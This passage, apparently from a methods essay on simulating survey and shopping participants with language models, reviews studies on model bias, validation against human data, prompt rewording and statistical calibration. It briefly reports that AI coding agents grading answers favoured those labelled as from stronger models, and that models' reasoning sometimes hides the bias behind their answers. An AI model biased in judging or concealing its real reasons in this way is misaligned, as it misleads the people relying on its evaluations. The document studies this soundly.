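Models also make the opposite error and mention things that don't influence their choices. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about applicants' backgrounds far more than other models did, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. Of 30 hidden biases that the other models showed, 17 had no significant effect on Grok's decisions. So a bus driver who complains about surveillance may have chosen the plain doorbell for its price, and one who talks only about price may have avoided the camera. The matched products are the main evidence that the camera influenced the choice. The written reasons can only suggest why it did.

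### Reading traces for misread questions

A model's reasoning can be useful even when it doesn't explain the answer. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, use it to find questions that people could interpret differently. Their system creates 50 personas and gives each one a draft study, one question at a time. The personas run on GLM-5.2, an open model whose full reasoning the system can record. For each question, another model reads all 50 reasoning traces and a list of known design errors, then reports any problems, quoting from the traces.

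One draft survey asked how often people had encountered AI-made content in the past 30 days. A persona who knew little about AI answered "not sure" because they wouldn't recognize such content. Another answered "often" because they were good at spotting it. The question was supposed to measure exposure, but both answers depended partly on the persona's skill at recognizing AI-made content. The researcher could discover this without believing either persona was realistic.

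Hazra and colleagues tested the system on a 112-question survey. They compared its criticisms with those from Claude Opus 4.6, which read the survey without any simulation, and from a pilot with six people, only two of whom commented. Four of the authors rated some of the criticisms from 0 to 3 until they largely agreed with one another, then divided up the rest. The system found 49 important problems that Claude missed, and missed 11 that Claude found. Average quality was similar, at 2.44 for the system and 2.31 for Claude, while the human comments averaged 1.53.

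It isn't clear that the traces caused the advantage. The system used the newer Claude Opus 4.8 to write its criticisms, so part of the advantage may come from a better model. The comparison also covers only one survey, which a co-author designed.

In the doorbell study, traces might show that some simulated drivers assume the camera uploads video to the company, while others assume it films the whole street or needs a monthly subscription. The researcher would then know that the model interprets "video doorbell" as several different products. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning often fails to explain the answer that follows it, and their method doesn't require it to. So a trace about surveillance shows that the model can interpret the doorbell that way, but not how many purchases that interpretation prevented.

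### Repeating the study with another model family

Repeating the study with a second model can show whether the objection is particular to the first. In *MatrAIx*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran eight tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, using simulated users with the same kinds of personas. They advise reporting the model as part of the result and checking important findings with more than one model. Two of their three models come from the same developer, so a stronger check would use models from several developers.

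Models can differ greatly in their everyday choices. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 tasks to six models, 100 times each, and to 100 Americans. One task was to buy a fruit basket, either for $50 at a farmers' market or for $45 at a chain store. Claude chose the market every time, and 76 percent of the people chose it, but none of the other five models chose it more than 5 percent of the time. A researcher who used only Claude would have reached the opposite conclusion about simulated shoppers from one who used only GPT-4o.

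In another task, a battery cost $12.50 from a retailer that sells customers' data and $15 from one that doesn't. All six models paid the extra $2.50 every time, compared with 70 percent of the people. Switching between these models would not have revealed the difference, because all six made the same choice even though they came from four developers. The models are now outdated, and privacy was an explicit part of the task, so this wasn't value spillover. But the result shows that models can agree with each other without resembling people.

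The loan and hiring study also found leanings shared across different companies' models. Every hidden gender bias it detected favored women, and every hidden racial or ethnic bias favored minorities. If only one model family refuses the video doorbell, the cause is probably the model rather than the product description. If all of them refuse it, the researcher still can't tell whether the models share a bias or are portraying bus drivers realistically.

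### Comparing the results with people

Researchers need human data to determine whether the refusals are realistic. One way to use it is to check whether simulated participants reproduce well-established effects. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, rebuilt 12 published experiments and scored 45 hypotheses that later human studies had supported. They tested ten models with four kinds of prompt, and each combination of model and prompt simulated 6,588 participants.

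For each hypothesis, they estimated how strongly the human data and the simulated data each supported an effect. In its simplest form, their agreement score is

agreement = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

where h is the probability of an effect given the human data and a is the same for the simulated data. If h is 0.95 and a is 0.90, the score is 0.86. If a is only 0.10, the score falls to 0.14. For effects that have a direction, a fuller version also distinguishes positive from negative ones. Average scores for the 40 combinations ranged from 0.36 to 0.59.

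Where people showed a clear effect in either direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the results in the right direction, 54 percent were less than half or more than twice the human size, so roughly a quarter of the simulated effects were about right in both direction and size. In one famous experiment, people switch from a safe option to a risky one when the wording describes losses instead of gains. The models often chose the safe option under both wordings, much as the simulated bus drivers refuse the camera with or without a recommendation.

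These 12 experiments cover reasoning, economic games and social judgment, but none tests preferences for household technology. A model that did well on them could still object to doorbells more often than people do. Liu and colleagues also found that the best combination of model and prompt differed between the three areas, so success in one area is weak evidence of success in another.

For the doorbells, the researcher would have to ask people directly. Arunasalam and colleagues paid each of their 100 participants $10 for about an hour of tasks, so a single question about doorbells would cost little. A sample of 100 is enough to detect an extreme error. If 70 of 100 people refuse the camera, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 79 percent, which excludes the simulation's 98 percent refusal rate. A sample that size couldn't distinguish a simulated rate of 75 percent from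 the human rate.

The participants should be bus drivers, or at least resemble them in age and income, and they should see the same wording and prices as the model. Even then, the participants and the model are both making imaginary purchases. Arunasalam and colleagues say their participants may have noticed the ethical side of a task and picked the more admirable answer. The British respondents choosing a heating system may have done the same.

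## Preventing and reducing the problem

If a study of recommendations uses a video doorbell and the model refuses cameras far more often than people do, the simplest remedy is to choose a product that raises no such objection. Researchers can also use an abstract good and set its value, as experimental economists do.

### Setting the value of each option

In an *induced value* experiment, the researcher tells participants what each option is worth to them and pays them accordingly. A buyer who is told a unit is worth $10 and buys it for $7 earns $3. For this to work, participants have to want more of the reward, and the reward has to depend on their choices. The reward also has to outweigh any other feelings they have about the task, a condition called *dominance*, so that a dislike of cameras would not affect the results.

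*Neutral wording*, which leaves the traded good unnamed, serves the same purpose. For example, Plott and Smith called the good only a "commodity" in their instructions for a market experiment.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, examined how far the rules of experimental economics carry over to language models. Nobody can pay a model, so a promised payment is only a sentence in the prompt. They still recommend including the usual payment rule, mainly to keep the results comparable with human experiments. They also advise against personas unless the research question requires them, as it usually does in consumer research.

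The study tested the payment rule on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Each model made 25 decisions about dividing 100 points, either between two accounts, one of which would pay out at random, or between itself and another person. Mentioning a payment made little difference to how consistent the choices were, and Qwen became less consistent as the stakes rose. The study listed neutral wording as a principle of human experiments but didn't test it on the models.

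Consistency doesn't establish dominance, because a model could consistently refuse cameras. The same paper's dictator game, in which one player divides $100 with another who has no say, is more informative. GPT-4o consistently gave away $50, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen all gave more than human players did. Keeping all the money would have paid the most, so the stated payoff didn't determine these choices. Similarly, a dollar value attached to a video doorbell might not outweigh a model's objection to surveillance. But sharing money is an openly moral choice, and a model has less to object to when a good is unnamed.

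In an abstract version of the doorbell study, good A costs $25 and is worth $40 to the buyer. Good B costs $60 and is worth $100 if it works well and $50 if it doesn't. If both outcomes are equally likely, B is worth $75 on average, and either good leaves the buyer $15 ahead. The treatment prompt adds that a friend who owns B says it works well. If this raises the chance that it works well to 70 percent, B is worth $85 on average and leaves the buyer $25 ahead. The prompt has to leave B's value uncertain because a recommendation can't change a value that the prompt states exactly.

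Abstract wording loses the realism that made everyday products attractive for experiments. Advice from a friend may also work through trust or a wish to own what friends own, and the abstract version removes most of that. Models' training data contains a great deal about doorbells and nothing about good B. Abstract wording can confuse human participants too, as it did in the logic puzzle about cards, so the comparison with people may get worse.

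An abstract task may also replace one unrealistic tendency with another. In decisions about risk, GPT-4o and DeepSeek both averaged 1.000 on an index where 1 means perfectly consistent choices, while the human averages that Wang and colleagues cite range from 0.881 to 0.980. A simulated buyer of good B might therefore express no opinion on surveillance but choose more consistently than real shoppers do.

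### Giving the model a preference

Another option is to keep the product but state the buyer's preference in the prompt. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* to study whether models give in to social pressure. The model took part in a meeting to decide whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt stated, for example, "Your current private preference is: Apple", and then reported that other members preferred the banana, so a vote for the banana counted as conformity.

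Bito and colleagues gave every simulated voter the same stated preference at the start, whichever fruit the model itself tended to choose. They also ran every condition with the fruits swapped and averaged the two results, in case one fruit was easier to abandon than the other. They repeated each condition 120 times on six models. Four of the models conformed more when the vote was public than when it was secret.

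The stated preference did not prevent floor and ceiling effects. Llama 3.1 70B conformed in every run once the vote was public, so Bito and colleagues couldn't measure whether a continuing relationship with the group would have increased conformity further. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of the four social conditions in the main experiment. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to a public vote, but conformed much more when it was also told that the vote would count in a performance review.

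In a shopping version, half of the simulated bus drivers would lean toward one product and half toward the other. The friend would recommend whichever product the driver didn't favor, and the researcher would count how many switched. The researcher should first do a run without any recommendation. If 40 percent of the drivers who supposedly lean toward the video doorbell still buy the plain one, the stated preference hasn't overridden the model's objection to video doorbells.

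The preference also has to be mild. In the phone-case experiments, stating a definite taste stopped the spread of an unrelated trait but also weakened an effect the researchers wanted to keep. Stating that the user had no preference often failed to stop the spread. "You lean slightly toward the video doorbell" should let a friend's advice influence the choice more than "You strongly prefer it", although no study described here has compared such wordings.

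### Pretested products, and more of them

A pretest can identify charged products before the experiment begins. In research with people, a separate group rates the candidate products. A simulation also needs a pretest on the model, because a product that seems ordinary to people may be charged for the model.

A researcher might pretest 40 household products without a recommendation and keep those that the model buys in 20 to 80 percent of runs, which leaves room for purchases to rise or fall. The selection should use only these control runs, since picking products that respond well to recommendations would bias the experiment toward finding an effect. The main experiment needs fresh runs, because some products will have passed the pretest by luck. The researcher would have to repeat the pretest for each new model.

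Selecting products narrows the claim. If every product with a camera or microphone fails the pretest, the study can't support conclusions about smart-home devices.

Using many products limits the bias from any that provoke a moral or political stance without the researcher noticing. Hullman and colleagues cite an argument from 1973 that researchers should treat the materials in an experiment as a sample, because they usually want to generalize to other materials of the same type. Suppose a recommendation raises purchases by 20 points for ordinary products and by half a point for those with cameras. A study of the doorbell alone would find an effect of half a point. A study of 20 products would find an average of about 19 points if only the doorbell had a camera, and about 15 if five of the products did. Adding products reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, so the researcher should also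 report the results for each product.

### Rewording the question

Changing the prompt takes less work than changing the products. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) tested whether several rewordings of the prompt reduced social desirability bias. It used ten questions from a 2020 survey of American voters, on subjects such as refugees, gun laws and health insurance. Each condition had 5,441 simulated respondents, who matched the human sample in their overall mix of age, sex, race, party and other traits.

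Five people judged which answer to each question would make a respondent look good, and found one for nine of the ten questions. Where the options formed no scale, Chapala and colleagues measured the bias as

gap = share of simulated respondents giving the desirable answer − share of people giving it

For questions with a scale, the gap is the difference in average position divided by the length of the scale. A positive gap means the model gives the desirable answer too often. With the original wording, the average gap was positive in all three models tested.

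They then tried four changes. One put the questions and persona in the third person, so "Do you favor an increase" in health insurance spending became "How would this respondent assess if there should be an increase", and "I am" became "The respondent is". This change also gave four of the ten questions more neutral wording. Another reversed the question, for example by asking about prohibiting refugees rather than allowing them. The other two added instructions, one to value logic and objectivity and the other to answer sincerely because nobody would judge the answers.

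The table gives the average change in the size of the gap, ignoring its direction, so a negative number means the answers moved closer to the human ones. It also includes a follow-up test of the third-person wording without the other edits. An asterisk marks changes whose 95 percent interval across questions excluded zero.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of gap with original wording | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
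| Third person, plus neutral wording on some questions | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Third person only | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Reversed question (six questions) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Instruction to be logical | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Promise of no judgment | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

Third-person wording was the most useful change, but it removed only about a fifth of the gap in the two models it helped. With the full rewording, GPT-4.1 mini's gap fell from 0.43 to 0.27 on whether growing racial diversity makes the country a better place to live. Promising not to judge, a standard technique in surveys of people, made GPT-4.1 mini's answers worse. Chapala and colleagues suggest that talk of honesty may remind a model that someone is evaluating it, but they didn't test this.

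Reversing a question can also change its meaning. The original question on gender roles asked whether a family is better off if the man works and the woman stays at home. The reversed version asked about couples who share the work inside and outside the home. A respondent could reasonably call both arrangements good. With the reversed version, all three models' answers moved much further from the human answers.

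These results come from political questions and old models. On all nine questions, left-leaning respondents gave the desirable answer more often, so the results can't separate a wish to look good from a political leaning. They do support trying "Which doorbell would this bus driver choose?" in the doorbell study instead of "You are a bus driver. Which doorbell do you choose?" The change might help if the model's choice comes from its own preference, but would probably help less if it comes from a mistaken assumption that most bus drivers dislike cameras.

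A researcher who tries several wordings and keeps the one closest to human answers needs to test it on separate data. Hullman and colleagues describe how Manning and Horton split their scenarios into two groups, using one to find the best prompts and the other to measure those prompts' accuracy. In a product study, the researcher could choose a wording using ten products and test it on ten others.

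Results are mixed for other changes to the prompt, such as asking the model to weigh costs and benefits, revealing the experiment's design or adding details to the persona.

### Telling the model to ignore politics

No published study appears to have tested an instruction such as "Ignore politics" in a consumer choice. In the nearest tests, Betley and colleagues asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to grade written answers. The same model had written all the answers, but labels attributed them to different models. Both agents gave higher scores to answers labelled as coming from a more capable model. An instruction to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

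In the Donation Bet, where an estimate decided whether money went to a good cause, the system prompt from Anthropic's claude.ai website often greatly reduced the bias of Claude models. The models' reasoning still didn't disclose the remaining bias. An instruction to set preferences aside can also fail, as the weekend-activities test showed. The instruction to value logic and objectivity, similar in spirit to "Ignore politics", made GPT-4.1 mini's survey answers less like people's.

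Even if a model obeys, the instruction may be too narrow or too broad. The model might not treat an objection to surveillance as political, and so keep refusing the doorbell. Or it might discard real political differences. When Chapala and colleagues removed party and ideology from GPT-4.1 mini's personas, the distance between its answers and people's roughly doubled, from 0.090 to 0.186 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their questions were political, so the loss would probably be smaller for doorbells. But real buyers' politics may matter for products such as electric cars, and the instruction could erase a difference the researcher ought to keep.

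A test of the instruction should therefore include personas with a stated reason to object. With a good instruction, ordinary bus-driver personas would buy the video doorbell about as often as real bus drivers do, while a persona who campaigns against surveillance would still refuse it. If the campaigner buys it too, the instruction has overridden the persona. The researcher should also try an irrelevant instruction of the same length, such as "Ignore the weather", to check whether any extra sentence changes the answers.

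### Correcting the results with a human sample

None of these changes guarantees that the remaining errors are small. *Statistical calibration* takes a different approach. It accepts that the simulated answers are biased and uses a human sample to estimate and remove the bias. In the version that Hullman and colleagues describe first, called prediction-powered inference, the estimate of an average is

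corrected estimate = H − λ × (S₁ − S₂)

H is the average answer of the people in the human sample. S₁ is the average simulated answer from personas matched one-to-one to those people. S₂ is the average simulated answer from a much larger number of other personas. λ is the weight given to the simulation. Researchers calculate it from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, and it is close to zero when the simulated answers don't help predict the human ones.

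The difference S₁ − S₂ shows whether the people in the human sample happen to be unusual in a way the model can detect. The model's overall bias appears in both terms, so it cancels out.

In an invented example, 400 real bus drivers choose between the doorbells, half of them after a friend's recommendation. The researcher simulates the same 400 drivers and another 10,000 in each condition, and λ is 0.5.

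| Share choosing the video doorbell | Real drivers (H) | Same drivers, simulated (S₁) | Other simulated drivers (S₂) | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without recommendation | 25% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| With recommendation | 37% | 27% | 29% | 38% |
| Effect | 12 points | 7 points | 9 points | 13 points |

In the second row, the calculation is 37 − 0.5 × (27 − 29) = 38. The simulated versions of the real drivers who heard the recommendation bought slightly less often than other simulated drivers, which suggests that these real drivers were a little less inclined to buy than usual. The correction therefore raises the human figure by one point. The large simulation alone would have given an effect of 9 points.

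When a model refuses the video doorbell in every run, the formula gives S₁ = S₂ = 0, and the corrected estimate equals the human one. Calibration keeps the objection from biasing the result, but answers that never vary add no information.

How much a simulation adds depends on the correlation r between the real and simulated answers of the same people. With n people and N other personas, the best choice of λ makes the estimate of an average as precise as one from

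n / (1 − r² / (1 + n/N))

people without any simulation. For 200 people and 10,000 personas, a correlation of 0.35 is worth 27 extra participants, and a correlation of 0.7 is worth about 185. Better prompts can therefore make calibration more useful, even though they can't replace it.

Combining human and simulated answers has so far produced modest gains in precision. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and the result was at best as precise as 11,275 human decisions. For a simple average, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the human and simulated decisions. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers in each of two large surveys and increased the effective sample size by up to 14 percent.

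The method depends on several assumptions. The human participants and the additional personas have to come from the same population, or the researcher has to weight them so that they match. Without weighting, answers from students can't calibrate a simulation of bus drivers. The model must not have learned from the human answers in the sample, and the researcher must not have used them to tune the prompt. The mathematical guarantees apply to large samples, so a single small study can still miss the true value.

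A related method, from Ludwig and colleagues, uses the human sample to estimate the model's error for each kind of case and subtracts that error from the simulated answers. If the model understates camera purchases by 30 points and purchases of other products by 2, the researcher adds these amounts back. Adding 30 points to both conditions would correct the purchase rate but leave the measured effect of the recommendation at half a point. The researcher needs human answers from both conditions to learn how the error differs between them.

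Hullman and colleagues ask whether calibration is needed, since a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the bias reliably may be able to use those answers alone. The added complexity of calibration makes most sense when participants are expensive and greater precision could change a decision.

### Real buyers who refuse

Some people refuse video doorbells on principle, so a simulation should match the rate at which real people refuse. Removing every such refusal would create a new error. Suppose 30 percent of real bus drivers would never buy one, and a recommendation raises purchases among the rest from 50 to 73 percent. The true effect across all drivers is 0.7 × 23, or about 16 points. A simulation in which nearly everyone refuses would give an effect close to zero, while one without any refusals would give 23 points.

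Making a model's choices more like people's can mean making it refuse more often, as in the ultimatum game. One player offers the other a share of 100 coins, and if the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers as unfair, although this costs them money. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins when they had no persona. Human acceptance rose more gradually with the size of the offer.

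Kitadai and colleagues then gave the models 1,000 personas based on the measured traits of 1,000 Americans, such as altruism, patience and attitudes to risk. The simulated players rejected more unfair offers. With all 21 traits, the distance between GPT-4o's responses and the human ones fell by 69 percent. Gemini's fell by 64 percent with six traits but by only 24 percent with all 21. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that Gemini may follow a long list of traits too literally and then accept too few offers. Fairness is central to this game, so the choice isn't neutral, but Gemini's results show that a correction can overshoot when the personas include more traits.

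Rewording a question can also make the error worse if the researcher hasn't checked the error's direction. In the rewording experiments, Llama 3.1 70B's support for gay marriage was already 17 points below that of the American respondents. Third-person wording, which was supposed to reduce an excess of socially desirable answers, widened the gap by another 19 points.

Deleting objections after the run can also distort the measured effect of a recommendation, because the recommendation may persuade some objectors. Suppose that without a recommendation, 40 of 100 simulated drivers reject the video doorbell over surveillance, and 30 of the other 60 buy it. If the recommendation persuades 10 of the objectors and changes nothing else, purchases rise from 30 to 40, an effect of 10 percentage points. If the researcher then deletes every refusal that cites surveillance, the purchase rate is 30 of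 60 without the recommendation and 40 of 70 with it, and the effect shrinks to about 7 points. The two groups are no longer comparable, because the treatment influenced which runs the researcher kept.

Replacing unusable answers with new runs can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues note that researchers commonly discard replies in which a model refuses to take part and continue until they have enough valid ones. Of the 12 published studies they reviewed, only four reported how often this happened. They recommend always reporting the proportion of discarded replies. A study with two conditions should report it for each.

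If a survey shows what share of bus drivers object to cameras, the researcher can give the objection to that share of the personas and use the same personas in both conditions. The share will then be correct, but the personas may not behave as real drivers would. When Takahashi and Park wrote privacy types into their personas in roughly the Dutch proportions, the model exaggerated the differences between the types.

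If no human rate is available, the researcher should report the results with and without the affected products. The researcher should identify these products from the pretest or from a comparison of matched products, before anyone looks at the effect of the recommendation. In the earlier example, the average effect was 15 points across all 20 products and 20 points without the five that had cameras. Both figures support the claim that recommendations increase purchases, and reporting both shows how much the estimated effect depends on the camera products.

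If the researcher can study only the doorbell, they can instead calculate the effect for a range of possible refusal rates. The simulated effect is 23 points among people who don't object, so the overall effect would be 23 points if nobody refused on principle, 16 if 30 percent did and 9 if 60 percent did. This range assumes that the simulation is accurate for people who don't object, which only human data can confirm.
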